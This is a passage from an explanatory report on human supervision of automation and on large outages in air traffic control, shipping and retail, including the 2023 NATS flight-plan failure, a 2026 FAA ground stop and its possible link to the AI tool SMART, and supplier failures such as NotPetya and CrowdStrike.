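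The rank correlation between automation and performance would be 1 if performance always improved with more automation and −1 if it always got worse. It averaged 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 after a failure. The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went beyond analysing information and started to choose actions, as SMART does when it makes recommendations.

The failure result is less certain than the routine one. It draws on only nine of the 18 experiments, and it was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.03), which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is also a rank correlation, which shows that performance tended to get worse but not by how much.

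Experiments outside the meta-analysis have had mixed results. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 university students spent an hour and a half supervising either an aid that highlighted conflicts or one that resolved them. Each aid missed six of 30 conflicts. Students with the highlighting aid were faster to fix the conflicts it missed, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

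But in the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people who had only the highlighter were by far the most likely to miss its failure. The different failure rates may explain this, because someone whose highlighter has already missed several conflicts has more reason to keep checking the other aircraft than someone who has never seen it fail. If so, a simple aid that rarely fails can cause as much complacency as an advanced one.

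How well people recover may also depend on which part of the task a system takes over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that people recovered less well when automation carried out the actions. When automation chose between options, people reported less workload and had better situation awareness. This does not fully agree with the meta-analysis, which places the danger at the point where automation starts choosing.

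### The dispute over nuclear crews

The most serious challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from a study of professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed crews following realistic procedures, with different amounts of computer support, in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers found no extra harm when something failed. They concluded that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work.

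Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim, because a valve in the plant had failed while the computer support kept working. The experiment measured awareness by asking crews which readings were important, but their knowledge of the current readings would have been more relevant. With only eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop.

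A working aid can help people cope with a broken plant, just as a working SMART could help planners cope with a storm. But this doesn't show how people would manage if the aid itself broke.

However, the reply doesn't show that the trade-off exists among professionals either. The researchers who wrote it also developed the lumberjack idea, and they concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings. It would be reasonable to plan for the trade-off in air traffic control, where a missed failure could be catastrophic, but the size of the trade-off isn't known.

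### Quiet periods, tiredness and trust

Automation can help controllers more in heavy traffic than in light traffic. Claudatos (2018), in *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, analysed data from eight retired controllers who worked with and without automation of their routine tasks. They were significantly worse at detecting conflicts in heavy traffic when they worked without the automation, but the decline was too small to be statistically significant when they had it. However, they were slowest to detect conflicts when traffic was light and the automation was on, perhaps because they had too little to do.

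Being good at the manual task helps people take over. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, tested how well participants could judge whether two aircraft would conflict, then had them supervise automation that sometimes failed. Those who had done better on the manual test stepped in faster and more accurately. This supports Bainbridge's worry about losing practice, but manual skill left much of the variation between people unexplained, so someone can be excellent at spotting conflicts and still be poor at supervising a machine that does it.

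In their 2025 experiment, Griffiths and colleagues paused the simulation every three minutes to ask the students how they felt. Students fixed fewer of the conflicts the automation missed when they were more tired or busier than usual. They fixed more when they trusted the automation more than usual, the opposite of what we would expect if trust made them complacent. In an earlier experiment, the same group found that higher trust made people slower. Asking staff how much they trust a system is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether they are checking it.

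A single failure does not necessarily make people more careful. In a simulation reported by General Aviation News (2009), controllers with more automation were still slower to detect the next failure after the automation had failed once. A researcher quoted in the article had expected the first failure to make controllers more cautious.

A system that gradually gets worse is harder to catch. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that was 75% or 90% accurate at first and, in some cases, later lost 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants were less likely to report a small loss if the aid had started at 90%.

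People seem to have given the better aid more benefit of the doubt. On the numbers alone, its fall from 90% to 85% accuracy should have been easier to notice than the other aid's fall from 75% to 70%. Over 100 decisions, the first fall raises the expected number of errors by half, from 10 to 15, while the second raises it by only a fifth, from 25 to 30. People did become more likely to report problems the longer they watched.

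### From ninety minutes to a career

These experiments differ from real work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The students in the 2025 experiment had about an hour of training on the simulator. A licensed controller knows the airspace, has handled thousands of conflicts and can often notice that something looks wrong before working out why. Using students may therefore exaggerate how badly people cope.

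The failure rates probably have the opposite effect. In that experiment, the automation missed one conflict in five, or about one every 15 minutes. If a real aid missed one in 10,000, a controller who dealt with 50 conflicts a shift for 200 shifts a year would see one failure a year. It is much harder to stay alert for a failure that happens once a year than for one that happens four times an hour.

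A single scripted failure is more realistic, since it takes people by surprise. But each participant provides only one observation, so researchers need many participants, and licensed controllers are hard to recruit in large numbers. Researchers also choose which failure to script, and a conflict that the software misses is easier to script than a wrong forecast that looks plausible.

An experiment lasting a few days can't measure skill fade. It can show how people perform after an hour of supervising automation, but airlines, ports and air traffic services need to know how they will perform after ten years.

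Controllers still keep aircraft apart themselves every day, so it is too early to find much skill fade in that core task. The traffic managers who use SMART are at greater risk of losing skills, but they have had it for less than three months. Pilots and ships' officers have worked with autopilots and satellite navigation for decades, so any long-term loss of skill should be easier to find among them.

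In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. The accident did not involve machine learning. It is a common example of the out-of-the-loop problem, but it is poor evidence of skill fade because the copilots may never have had the skill. French investigators found that they had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

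The *Marco Polo* grounding looks more like complacency than lost skill, because the crew trusted the chart and never tried to check their position by radar. Shipping companies have decided to retrain captains in traditional navigation, which suggests that they expect some skills to be rusty, but it does not show how much captains have forgotten.

Testing the same people repeatedly would provide better evidence. CANSO, the trade body for air traffic services, says the industry rarely measures how its staff are doing as closely as it measures traffic. Austria's provider, Austro Control, found in a study of its controllers that complex work sharpens their focus at first, then tires them and raises the risk of errors if they don't get enough breaks. A provider could study skill fade similarly, by giving controllers one exercise without automation every year and comparing their scores. Many controllers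 already return to a simulator for regular training.

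## What have the large air traffic outages shown?

In recent large outages, staff kept airborne flights safe but had to hold many others on the ground. The two clearest examples are the failure of Britain's flight planning system on 28 August 2023 and the nationwide ground stop in the United States on 13 November 2026. The British failure began in conventional software and the American one in a telecommunications network, and nobody has traced either to AI.

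### One flight plan and two places called DVL

On the morning of the British failure, an airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan listed waypoints, the named positions that mark an aircraft's route. Eurocontrol converted the plan to a standard European format, added more waypoints and sent the result to NATS.

A NATS program called FPRSA-R then had to pick out the part of the route that crossed UK airspace, so that controllers could see it. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened next:

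1. The program looked for the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and found a waypoint called APSOV.
2. It then looked for the exit point. The first candidate was SITET, but the program accepted only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol had added SITET, so the program rejected it.
3. It rejected the next candidate, ETRAT, for the same reason.
4. The third candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original plan did include a DVL, so the program accepted it. But that DVL was Devils Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code.

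The program calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before it entered. It treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself so that it could not send controllers false data.

More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another, but NATS found that six conditions had to occur together to stop the program. For example, the duplicates had to lie on either side of UK airspace, and the true exit point had to be missing from the airline's plan. FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without meeting this combination.

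The program was handling about three million plans a year, so a fault that occurs once in 15 million plans would appear about once every five years.

### A missing check

Both NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, defended stopping the whole program instead of setting one plan aside. Later messages often amend earlier ones, so losing a plan can corrupt the updates that follow. The program also could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. The reviewers still thought the program should have been able to quarantine the plan.

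Evidence that emerged after the review supports them. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have sent the Los Angeles plan to staff for manual handling and continued processing the others. That version contained a separate check that detected that the result was invalid. Frequentis Comsoft rewrote much of the software in 2021, and the new version left out the check. NATS had not known that the check existed.

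This weakens the argument that stopping was the only practical response, because an earlier version of the same program could have done better. It also makes the millions of earlier successful plans weaker evidence about the 2021 version than they seem.

There was also an older mistake. When the manufacturer wrote the code, it missed the part of NATS's design guide that described how to handle duplicate waypoints. A test written for that part could have exposed the omission even if nobody had thought of this particular flight, although NATS rightly says that nobody could test every possible combination.

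### Why the backup stopped too

When the main system disconnected, a second one took over automatically. It had its own power supply and data feed and was in a different room, but it ran the same software on the same kind of hardware. It received the same flight plan and disconnected too. All automatic processing had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

The backup was there mainly to protect against broken equipment, but no equipment had broken. The same flight plan stopped both systems, which is known as a common-cause failure. NATS uses different software for the main and backup systems in some of its most safety-critical services, such as radar and radio, but considered this too expensive for flight plans. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that its design should not have passed the backup a plan that had just stopped the main system.

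### Four and a half hours to find one message

Restarting FPRSA-R didn't help, because the system that supplied its flight plans kept each plan in a queue until FPRSA-R confirmed that the plan had been processed. FPRSA-R never confirmed the Los Angeles plan, so whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the queue delivered it again and FPRSA-R stopped.

The engineers had set up a separate queue to hold back new messages and did not realise that the faulty one was still waiting in the original queue. The program's log recorded an error but did not identify the flight.

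| Time | Work on the fault | Limit on flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop | None |
| 08:59 | On-site engineer tries restarting the software | None |
| 09:06 | On-site team phones a specialist at home | None |
| 10:12 | Specialist agrees to come in | None |
| 11:00 | Specialist still travelling | 360 |
| 11:47 | Specialist arrives | 360 |
| 11:53 | Team contacts a design expert and begins full restarts | 360 |
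| 12:39 | Design expert calls the manufacturer | 60 |
| 12:58 | Manufacturer has the faulty message isolated | 60 |
| 13:00 | Testing and repair continue | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last restrictions | None |

It was a public holiday, so the specialist was on call at home. After remote methods failed, he drove in through heavy traffic to do a full restart, which also failed. The team then called in the next level of expertise, as the procedure required. Nobody had overall responsibility for the incident, so nobody could decide that this was taking too long.

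The manufacturer's engineers isolated the message in only 19 minutes because they understood how the two systems worked together. If NATS had called them at 09:06, when it first phoned the specialist, automatic processing would have resumed at 10:54, just before the first restrictions took effect. This assumes that isolating the message would still have taken 19 minutes, and testing and repair another 89.

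That estimate is optimistic, because NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes by the time they called the manufacturer, which made its job easier. But even if finding the message had taken an hour longer, the system would have been restored before noon.

Paying for more engineers might have helped less. NATS estimated that having specialists on site at all times would take 102 extra staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. On the day of the outage, an on-site specialist would have saved the 95-minute wait for one to arrive, but the restart he tried could not have worked, so the main benefit would have been that the team gave up on restarts sooner. The reviewers recommended matching specialist cover to busy periods such as the summer.

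### Sixty plans an hour

NATS staff could type flight plans in by hand, but the main centre had only seven terminals for this. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour, or about 7.5% of the roughly 800 an hour that the automatic system handled on a busy day.

At those rates, the backlog would have grown by 740 plans an hour. It would have reached 2,960 after four hours and about 4,400 by 14:27, when the automatic system resumed.

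The true backlog was different, because NATS restricted traffic and airlines cancelled flights. Staff also had less time for new plans because they spent much of it updating plans for aircraft already in the air. The number of plans can also exceed the number of flights. NATS expected its first limit of 360 flights an hour to allow about 75% of demand, which implies demand of about 480 flights an hour, well below 800 plans. Some of the difference may be revised plans for the same flights.

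The next computer in the chain stored plans for flights due in the following four hours, so in principle NATS had until 12:32 before controllers ran out of information. But the stored plans started going out of date as soon as the updates stopped. Whenever an aircraft took off late or changed its route, somebody had to enter the change by hand. Staff could enter only about 60 changes an hour, and the store held thousands of flights.

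NATS therefore announced restrictions at 10:45, a little over two hours into the failure. It could not safely wait until the store was empty, because some aircraft due at 12:32 would take off long before then. Restrictions also did not affect flights already in the air or departures from outside the European region, such as those from the United States.

The reviewers asked whether NATS could store more plans or hire more people to enter them. NATS replied that storing more plans would mostly mean storing more outdated ones. Reaching 80% of automatic capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year, and would introduce more errors. The reviewers accepted that a full manual replacement was not justified.

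### How six hours became a week

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. Airlines cancelled flights for about 300,000 of them, another 95,000 had delays of more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The reviewers put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for airlines.

Some passengers did not get home until the following weekend, because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places and the remaining flights were nearly full. Suppose an airline cancels a flight with 162 passengers, and its later flights on that route have 180 seats and are 90% full. Each has 18 empty seats, so the airline needs nine flights to carry everyone. With two flights a day, the last passengers leave on the fifth day. An outage on a quiet winter day would probably have caused much less disruption.

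Poor communication made the disruption worse. The first conference call with airlines and airports began at 11:47, more than three hours after the failure. A group of regional airports learned of the failure from BBC News. According to Gatwick's record, NATS confirmed at 11:40 that it had identified the fault, over an hour before anyone had isolated the message. Airlines told the reviewers that an early warning would have been useful even if NATS had then fixed the problem quickly. NATS worried that such warnings could cause unnecessary disruption.

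NATS runs about 270 systems, and its investigation concluded that keeping a complete, up-to-date map of how they connect was "effectively impossible". Machine learning did not contribute to this difficulty. NATS classed this finding as minor, but the reviewers called it major, which seems right, since the engineers had lost hours to a poorly understood connection between two systems.

### A new router in Arkansas

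At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, controllers in the United States began having intermittent problems with radar and communications. The problems spread across 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilking*). The stop was the longest of its kind since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though it said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

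The trouble started in the network that connects the FAA's facilities. L3Harris, a contractor, runs the network and has been replacing its old copper lines with optical fibre. That work includes installing new routers, which pass data between parts of a network. A router at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, began sending huge numbers of connection attempts soon after a technician switched it on. Another, installed a few weeks earlier in Texas, also malfunctioned.

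The FAA reported about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Modern equipment could probably handle that rate, but the attempts overwhelmed older parts of the network. At times they affected both the primary and backup lines, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026), so switching to the backup was not a reliable fix.

Duffy later said that data had been "looping". This can happen when routers pass copies of a message to each other without detecting that they have already handled it. If every pass doubles the number of copies, one message becomes more than a thousand after ten passes. A fault at one small site can then disrupt places far away.

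L3Harris took several hours to find the source, according to CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026). The network stabilized once the company blocked the sites in Arkansas and Texas. As in Britain, the long delay came from not knowing what to isolate.

### Is the cause settled?

It isn't. Everyone involved agrees that a flood of messages from the new routers overwhelmed the network, but they disagree about why.

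L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent move from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. It has asked the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise says the router "functioned as it was configured by the installer".

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a more detailed account the next day, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A technician had tried and failed to install the Arkansas router on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, not realising that the main fibre line had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself properly. When he forced the change through, it set off a cascade on the backup copper line that Bedford called a "firestorm". Bedford described a "bad installation" as the preliminary root cause,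 according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026).

Duffy went further on 2 December, blaming the router's configuration and poor monitoring of the network, according to *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026). He called the outage the vendor's error and said the equipment was not defective. But he also said that L3Harris had not yet given his department its logs from the outage. Without them, it is hard to see how he could rule out the incompatibility that L3Harris describes.

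The accounts can be partly reconciled. A damaged line could have triggered the problem, the technician's decision could have let it spread, and an incompatibility could have turned it into a flood. The Texas router's malfunction is harder to explain, because a damaged line in Arkansas would account for it only if the router was reacting to the flood. If both routers had the same flaw or the same unsuitable settings, L3Harris's explanation or the manufacturer's would be more plausible.

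Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had failed after 68 others had gone smoothly. That record suggests something about El Dorado was unusual, but it is also compatible with a small risk at every site. If each installation had a 1% chance of causing such a flood, the chance of completing 68 without one would still be about 50%. On more than 60 other routers, the FAA has since switched off the function that caused the flood, a sensible precaution whichever explanation is right.

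In 2009, a technician at Harris, which became L3Harris in a later merger, misconfigured a router and caused an FAA outage that delayed 820 flights. The earlier case makes human error more plausible this time but does not prove it.

### Was SMART involved?

The ground stop came three days after the FAA extended SMART, its AI-supported planning tool, to the whole country. Many people suspected a connection. On the day of the outage, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was no indication of one, and transport officials repeated this the next day, according to Ortutay and Funk. Air Space Intelligence, which built SMART, denied that the tool or its integration with FAA systems had caused the outage.

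The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. The United States has had three nationwide ground stops in the past 25 years, so the chance that at least one would begin in any particular three-day period is about one in a thousand. But the FAA was replacing much of its equipment at the time, so many other changes could also have come just before an outage. One was the router in El Dorado, which started flooding the network soon after the technician turned it on. That happened on the afternoon of the outage, so it is a more likely cause than an event three days earlier.

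The repair also provides evidence against SMART having caused the outage. The network recovered when L3Harris blocked two sites where new routers had malfunctioned. If SMART had been overloading the network by itself, blocking those sites should not have fixed it. A bad recommendation from SMART would not disrupt radar and radio lines either. The remaining possibility is that SMART's data connections put extra load on a network that was already fragile, but this is not in any of the published explanations.

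The best evidence available to outsiders that SMART was not responsible for the outage is probably L3Harris's own account. The company blamed routers that it had installed itself. If SMART had overloaded its network, L3Harris could have escaped much of the blame by saying so. Official denials alone would be weak evidence, because the FAA had just promoted SMART as a success and the government had a financial reason to blame old equipment. It was seeking $30 billion for modernisation shortly before the outage and $50 billion shortly after.

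They still can't check it properly. The most useful test would be to compare the network's logs with SMART's records, minute by minute, to see whether SMART's traffic changed before the flood began. As of 2 December, even the Transportation Department did not have L3Harris's logs. House Democrats requested an audit of SMART in October, before the outage, and that audit could include this comparison.

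A link to SMART therefore seems unlikely, but the public has had to rely on statements from organisations with an interest in the answer. If a learned system ever contributes to an outage, outsiders will have the same difficulty showing that it did.

People also suspected the wrong cause in January 2023, when the FAA lost the system that sends pilots notices about hazards such as closed runways. It halted departures nationwide, and many people feared a cyberattack. No AI was involved, and the FAA later found that contract workers had deleted critical files. According to SmarterTravel, the stop ended shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time. It disrupted the morning's flights, whereas the 2026 stop lasted into the evening.

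### Safe in the air, stranded on the ground

The evidence on safety is strongest for Britain. NATS examined radar data, flight data, safety reports and warning system records covering 08:32 to 17:00, and found no safety incident caused by the failure. In the American outage of January 2023, flights already in the air landed safely.

Official and press accounts of the November 2026 outage mention no accident, but that is weaker evidence than a search of the records like the one NATS made. The danger was also greater, because American controllers were intermittently losing the tools they use to follow aircraft and speak to pilots. NATS's controllers still had radar and radio and were losing information about flights due later.

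In all three cases, staff protected the aircraft in the air by keeping others on the ground. This works as long as people notice the failure early enough and the remaining equipment can handle the flights already in the air. The FPRSA-R failure was easy to notice because the system stopped completely and set off an alarm. If it had instead sent controllers a plausible but wrong route, flights might have continued as normal for a while, with a greater risk to safety.

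An airline representative told the British reviewers that "safety cannot be an excuse for inefficiency", and long delays can themselves harm passengers. Some stranded passengers had packed their medication in suitcases they could no longer reach. One disabled passenger waited two days for a flight home from Portugal, and airport staff repeatedly refused her the wheelchair she had booked. She got home in considerable pain and had still not fully recovered months later.

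Regulators had paid less attention to this kind of harm. The Civil Aviation Authority decides which system changes to audit mainly on safety grounds. It did not audit the 2018 software or the 2021 rewrite, partly because it expected a failure to pose little danger to aircraft. That judgement proved correct, but it meant that no outside body checked a system whose failure could strand hundreds of thousands of people. The reviewers recommended that, when choosing what to audit, the authority also consider how much traffic each system's fallback can handle.

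## How has the failure of one supplier stopped ships, shops and airports?

Businesses that run ships, shops and airports often buy from the same suppliers, so one supplier's failure can stop work at otherwise unrelated companies. In five large failures between 2017 and 2025, recovery took from a few hours to several weeks. Published accounts attribute all five to attackers or conventional software, not AI.

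### How firms come to share a supplier

Software costs much more to write than to copy. If a warehouse program costs $20 million a year to maintain, a retailer that builds its own pays the whole amount, while a supplier with 100 customers can cover that cost by charging each of them $200,000. Buying makes sense for each retailer, but it leaves all 100 relying on the same program.

Several airlines may use the same airport check-in desk during a day, so the desk needs a program that works for all of them. Many airports use MUSE, made by the American company Collins Aerospace.

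Customers have little reason to know which suppliers a business depends on. A shopper deals with a supermarket, which pays a software company, which may rent its servers from another company. Even the supermarket's managers may not know all of their supplier's suppliers.

Links to a shared supplier can be hard to trace even after an attack. In October 2026, criminals threatened to publish data from 38 shipping lines, ports and related businesses, according to The Maritime Executive's *Massive Cyber Attack Threatens Release of Data from 38 Maritime Companies*. The types of files suggested that they came from one shared system. The security company Cydome suspected a system linked to CLT, a maritime software provider, but said the source was unconfirmed.

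### From a stopped program to an empty shelf

When a supermarket orders lettuce, its warehouse software checks the stock, picks the pallets with the earliest expiry dates and assigns them to a lorry. If the software stops, the lettuce is still in the building, but workers don't know which pallets to move or where to send them. A shop with two days' supply runs out on the third day, while the lettuce in the warehouse rots.

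A supplier's bad update can disable a company's own computers, which the company then has to repair. If a supplier's shared service stops, customers have to wait for the supplier to fix it or work without it. A shop can also lose deliveries because its distributor's computers have failed, even if its own are working. In August 2026, a cyberattack on CEVA Logistics disrupted European warehouses and delayed retailers' deliveries (TechRadar, *The CEVA Logistics data breach is having major knock-on effects across Europe*).

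### Maersk's surviving hard drive

In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread through a compromised update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, according to Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*. The shipping company Maersk used M.E.Doc in Ukraine, but an importer in New Jersey waiting for a Maersk container had probably never heard of it.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their data by paying. It spread widely inside Maersk partly because the company had not separated the parts of its network well. Security staff had asked for improvements in 2016, but Maersk did not make them, according to Privacy International's *Modest savings on security cost billions in remediation after NotPetya*. Employees switched to paper documents and spreadsheets, and took bookings through WhatsApp and personal email accounts.

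SecurityWeek reports that Maersk handled 80% of its normal workload with this fallback while it rebuilt its systems in ten days. By the estimate used for the port of Nagoya, the backlog would be (1 − 0.8) × 10, or two days' worth of work. That is slightly less than the backlog on Nagoya's landside after a much shorter outage, so a good fallback can make up for a much slower repair.

The 80% figure comes from Maersk's chairman, and because it is an average for a global company, some terminals could have stopped completely. But it fits the company's sales reasonably well. CIO Dive reports that customers moved bookings elsewhere and Maersk Line's volumes fell by 2.5%, which equals about 2.3 days of normal trade if the decline covers one quarter.

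To rebuild the network, Maersk needed a clean copy of Active Directory, the database that controls who can log in to which computers, and found one in Lagos. The local administrator removed the hard drive, and the company jet picked up the administrator and the drive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined Maersk's technology staff to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

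Few companies could hire that much help at short notice, and Maersk was lucky to have the Lagos copy. Other companies would therefore probably take longer than Maersk's ten days to recover. Even Maersk took two weeks to begin giving ordinary employees computers again.

Maersk put its own losses at $250 million to $300 million. Truckers and other companies in its supply chain lost tens of millions more.

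The company had a much milder incident in November 2026. An intruder took data from a local system that Maersk had inherited in an acquisition, but customers could still book and manage shipments as usual, according to Maersk's *IT security incident* (2026). Better separation between systems may have helped, but comparing the two outcomes is not a fair test of Maersk's defences, because this intruder copied data whereas NotPetya destroyed it.

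### Delta could not find its crews

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but more than eight million machines had already crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

Many of those machines could not start up properly to receive a correction, so people had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, eight million repairs would take two million hours. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online ten days later.

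The 2024 CrowdStrike outage disrupted several US airlines. Disruption eased the next day at the other large carriers, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to Claims Journal's *Delta Rejects CrowdStrike Criticism, Sees $500M Hit From Cyber Outage* (2024). SupplyChainBrain reports that Delta needed five days to restore its crew-tracking system. Flying's *IT Outage Cost Delta Air Lines $500 Million* explains that the airline could not locate pilots and flight attendants without that system.

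Small errors in crew records can ground many flights. Suppose a flight needs two pilots and four attendants, and each person's recorded location has a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all six records are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. At 80% accuracy, it falls to about 26%.

The records also keep changing during the repair. Each cancelled flight leaves a crew in the wrong city, and a crew that waits too long reaches its legal limit on working hours. Staff may find a complete crew in Denver at noon and discover by three o'clock that one of the pilots can no longer fly.

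Delta and CrowdStrike argued over who was to blame. CrowdStrike's update started the outage, but it doesn't fully explain why Delta took days longer to recover than other airlines that received the same update. The comparison is imperfect because the airlines had different route networks and numbers of affected computers, but it suggests that Delta's crew system caused much of the delay.

Delta reported in a financial filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), that the outage reduced its revenue by $380 million and added $170 million in expenses. Cancelled flights saved about $50 million in fuel, so the net cost was about $500 million. The airline's lawyer said the outage had disrupted travel for more than 1.3 million customers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Delta lobs another volley at CrowdStrike, outlines cost of meltdown*. Delta's net cost was therefore roughly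 $385 per affected customer, not counting the customers' own lost time or unreimbursed spending.

### Baristas, grocers and pens

Blue Yonder sells software for managing warehouses, stock and staff. On 21 November 2024 it discovered a ransomware attack on the services it runs for customers. Starbucks said the attack affected 11,000 stores in North America, according to ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms*. It disrupted the system for paying the stores' staff, but did not stop them from serving coffee.

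Five days after the attack, the British supermarket Sainsbury's said its service was working again, while Morrisons, another British supermarket, was still using backup systems in its warehouses for fresh food, according to ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*. Ten days after the attack, Blue Yonder said customers were still restoring their systems, according to Cyber Daily's *Blue Yonder recovery begins as customers restore operations* (2024).

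The pen manufacturer BIC told The Record that the Blue Yonder outage had not directly affected its operations but had delayed some shipments. BIC was working on contingency plans with its partners, so it probably relied on Blue Yonder indirectly, through them. A company that relies on a supplier indirectly can't prepare for an outage by reviewing only its own contracts.

United Natural Foods (UNFI), which distributes food to Whole Foods and other American grocers, found an intruder in its systems on 5 June 2025. It had to process orders manually, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and took about three weeks to restore electronic ordering. Distribution Strategy's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) puts the lost sales at $350 million to $400 million.

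UNFI sells roughly $85 million of goods a day, so it lost between four and five days' sales. If all the losses fell within the three weeks, it did about 80% of its normal business on average, much like Maersk. The company attributed $20 million of its costs to extra labour, spoilage and inefficient manual work. That seems reasonable compared with the sales it would have lost by stopping completely.

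UNFI expected the attack to reduce its net income by $50 million to $60 million and expected insurance to cover most of its losses, according to SecurityWeek's *United Natural Foods Projects Up to $400M Sales Hit From June Cyberattack*. UNFI's figures don't include the losses of grocers with empty shelves.

### Passengers check in by hand

On 19 September 2025, ransomware disrupted MUSE, Collins Aerospace's check-in software. DW's *Airport cyberattacks* (2025) lists Berlin, Brussels and London Heathrow among the worst-affected airports. At Heathrow, British Airways kept operating with a backup system while other airlines had delays, according to a timeline in *Collins Aerospace cyberattack*. Elsewhere, staff checked in passengers by hand.

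Five days later, Collins was still restoring the software and Berlin was still struggling, according to Insurance Journal's *Collins Aerospace Working on Restoring Software for Airlines Hit by Cyberattack* (2025).

Manual check-in works because the passenger is standing at the desk with a passport. Staff can check the passenger list and write a boarding pass without first finding out where everybody is, as Delta had to do with its crews. But manual check-in is slow. If a desk normally handles 30 passengers an hour but only 12 by hand, a flight with 180 passengers needs 15 desk-hours instead of six. An airport that already uses all its desks at busy times has to delay or cancel some flights.

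A smaller fault can leave enough capacity for work to continue. When a "global disruption" stopped some self-service kiosks at Singapore's Changi Airport on 2 November 2026, queues formed, but airline staff still checked passengers in at counters, according to AsiaOne's *'Global disruption' causes outage of some check-in kiosks at Changi Airport* (2026).

### Why some recovered sooner

The table compares the five failures. The third column lists people who probably didn't know they relied on the supplier, although none of the accounts includes a survey of them.

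| Failure | What stopped | Who probably didn't know | Fallback | Recovery | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Maersk's computers | Importers and truckers | Paper, spreadsheets, WhatsApp | 10 days to rebuild systems | $250–300 million for Maersk |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Over 8 million Windows machines | Airline passengers | Repairs and crew planning by hand | About a day at most large US airlines, 5 at Delta | About $500 million for Delta |
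| Blue Yonder, 2024 | Warehouse and staff software | Baristas, shoppers | Backup systems, manual pay records | 5 days or less for some, over 10 for others | No overall figure |
| UNFI, 2025 | Food ordering | Grocery shoppers | Manual orders | About 3 weeks | $350–400 million in sales |
| Collins, 2025 | Check-in and baggage software | Airline passengers | Manual check-in, some backup systems | More than 5 days | No overall figure |

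Restoring service can take much more or less time than repairing the software. Many passengers could fly while MUSE was down because staff could check them in by hand. At Delta, cancellations continued after many computers were working again because the airline still had to match crews to aircraft. A company that measures recovery only by the number of running servers could miss most of its customers' problems.

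A business can catch up more easily after a supplier fails if it can correct mistakes later. A coffee shop can pay employees for their usual hours and correct the amount next month, but a warehouse can't send out spoiled lettuce, and an airline can't fly a plane with only one of its two pilots.

Paper procedures helped most where employees knew the work well enough to improvise. Maersk's staff could take a booking by WhatsApp because they knew what information a booking needed, and Nagoya's crews kept loading ships for a similar reason. A company could therefore learn more about its fallback by running one warehouse without its software for a morning and counting the orders it ships than by checking that it has paper forms.

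Clean backups matter too, but they only restore data as it was when the backup was made. Suppose a warehouse backs up its data at midnight, its software fails at noon and staff work on paper for two days. The restored database will be missing two and a half days of stock movements. Staff must enter the paper records and check them against the shelves before the software can safely direct work again.

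Recent cases suggest that long recoveries remain common. In late November 2026, Brazil's Port of Santos was still restoring IT systems after weeks of work, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cyber Incident Disrupts IT Systems at Port of Santos for Weeks*.

### What difference did AI make?

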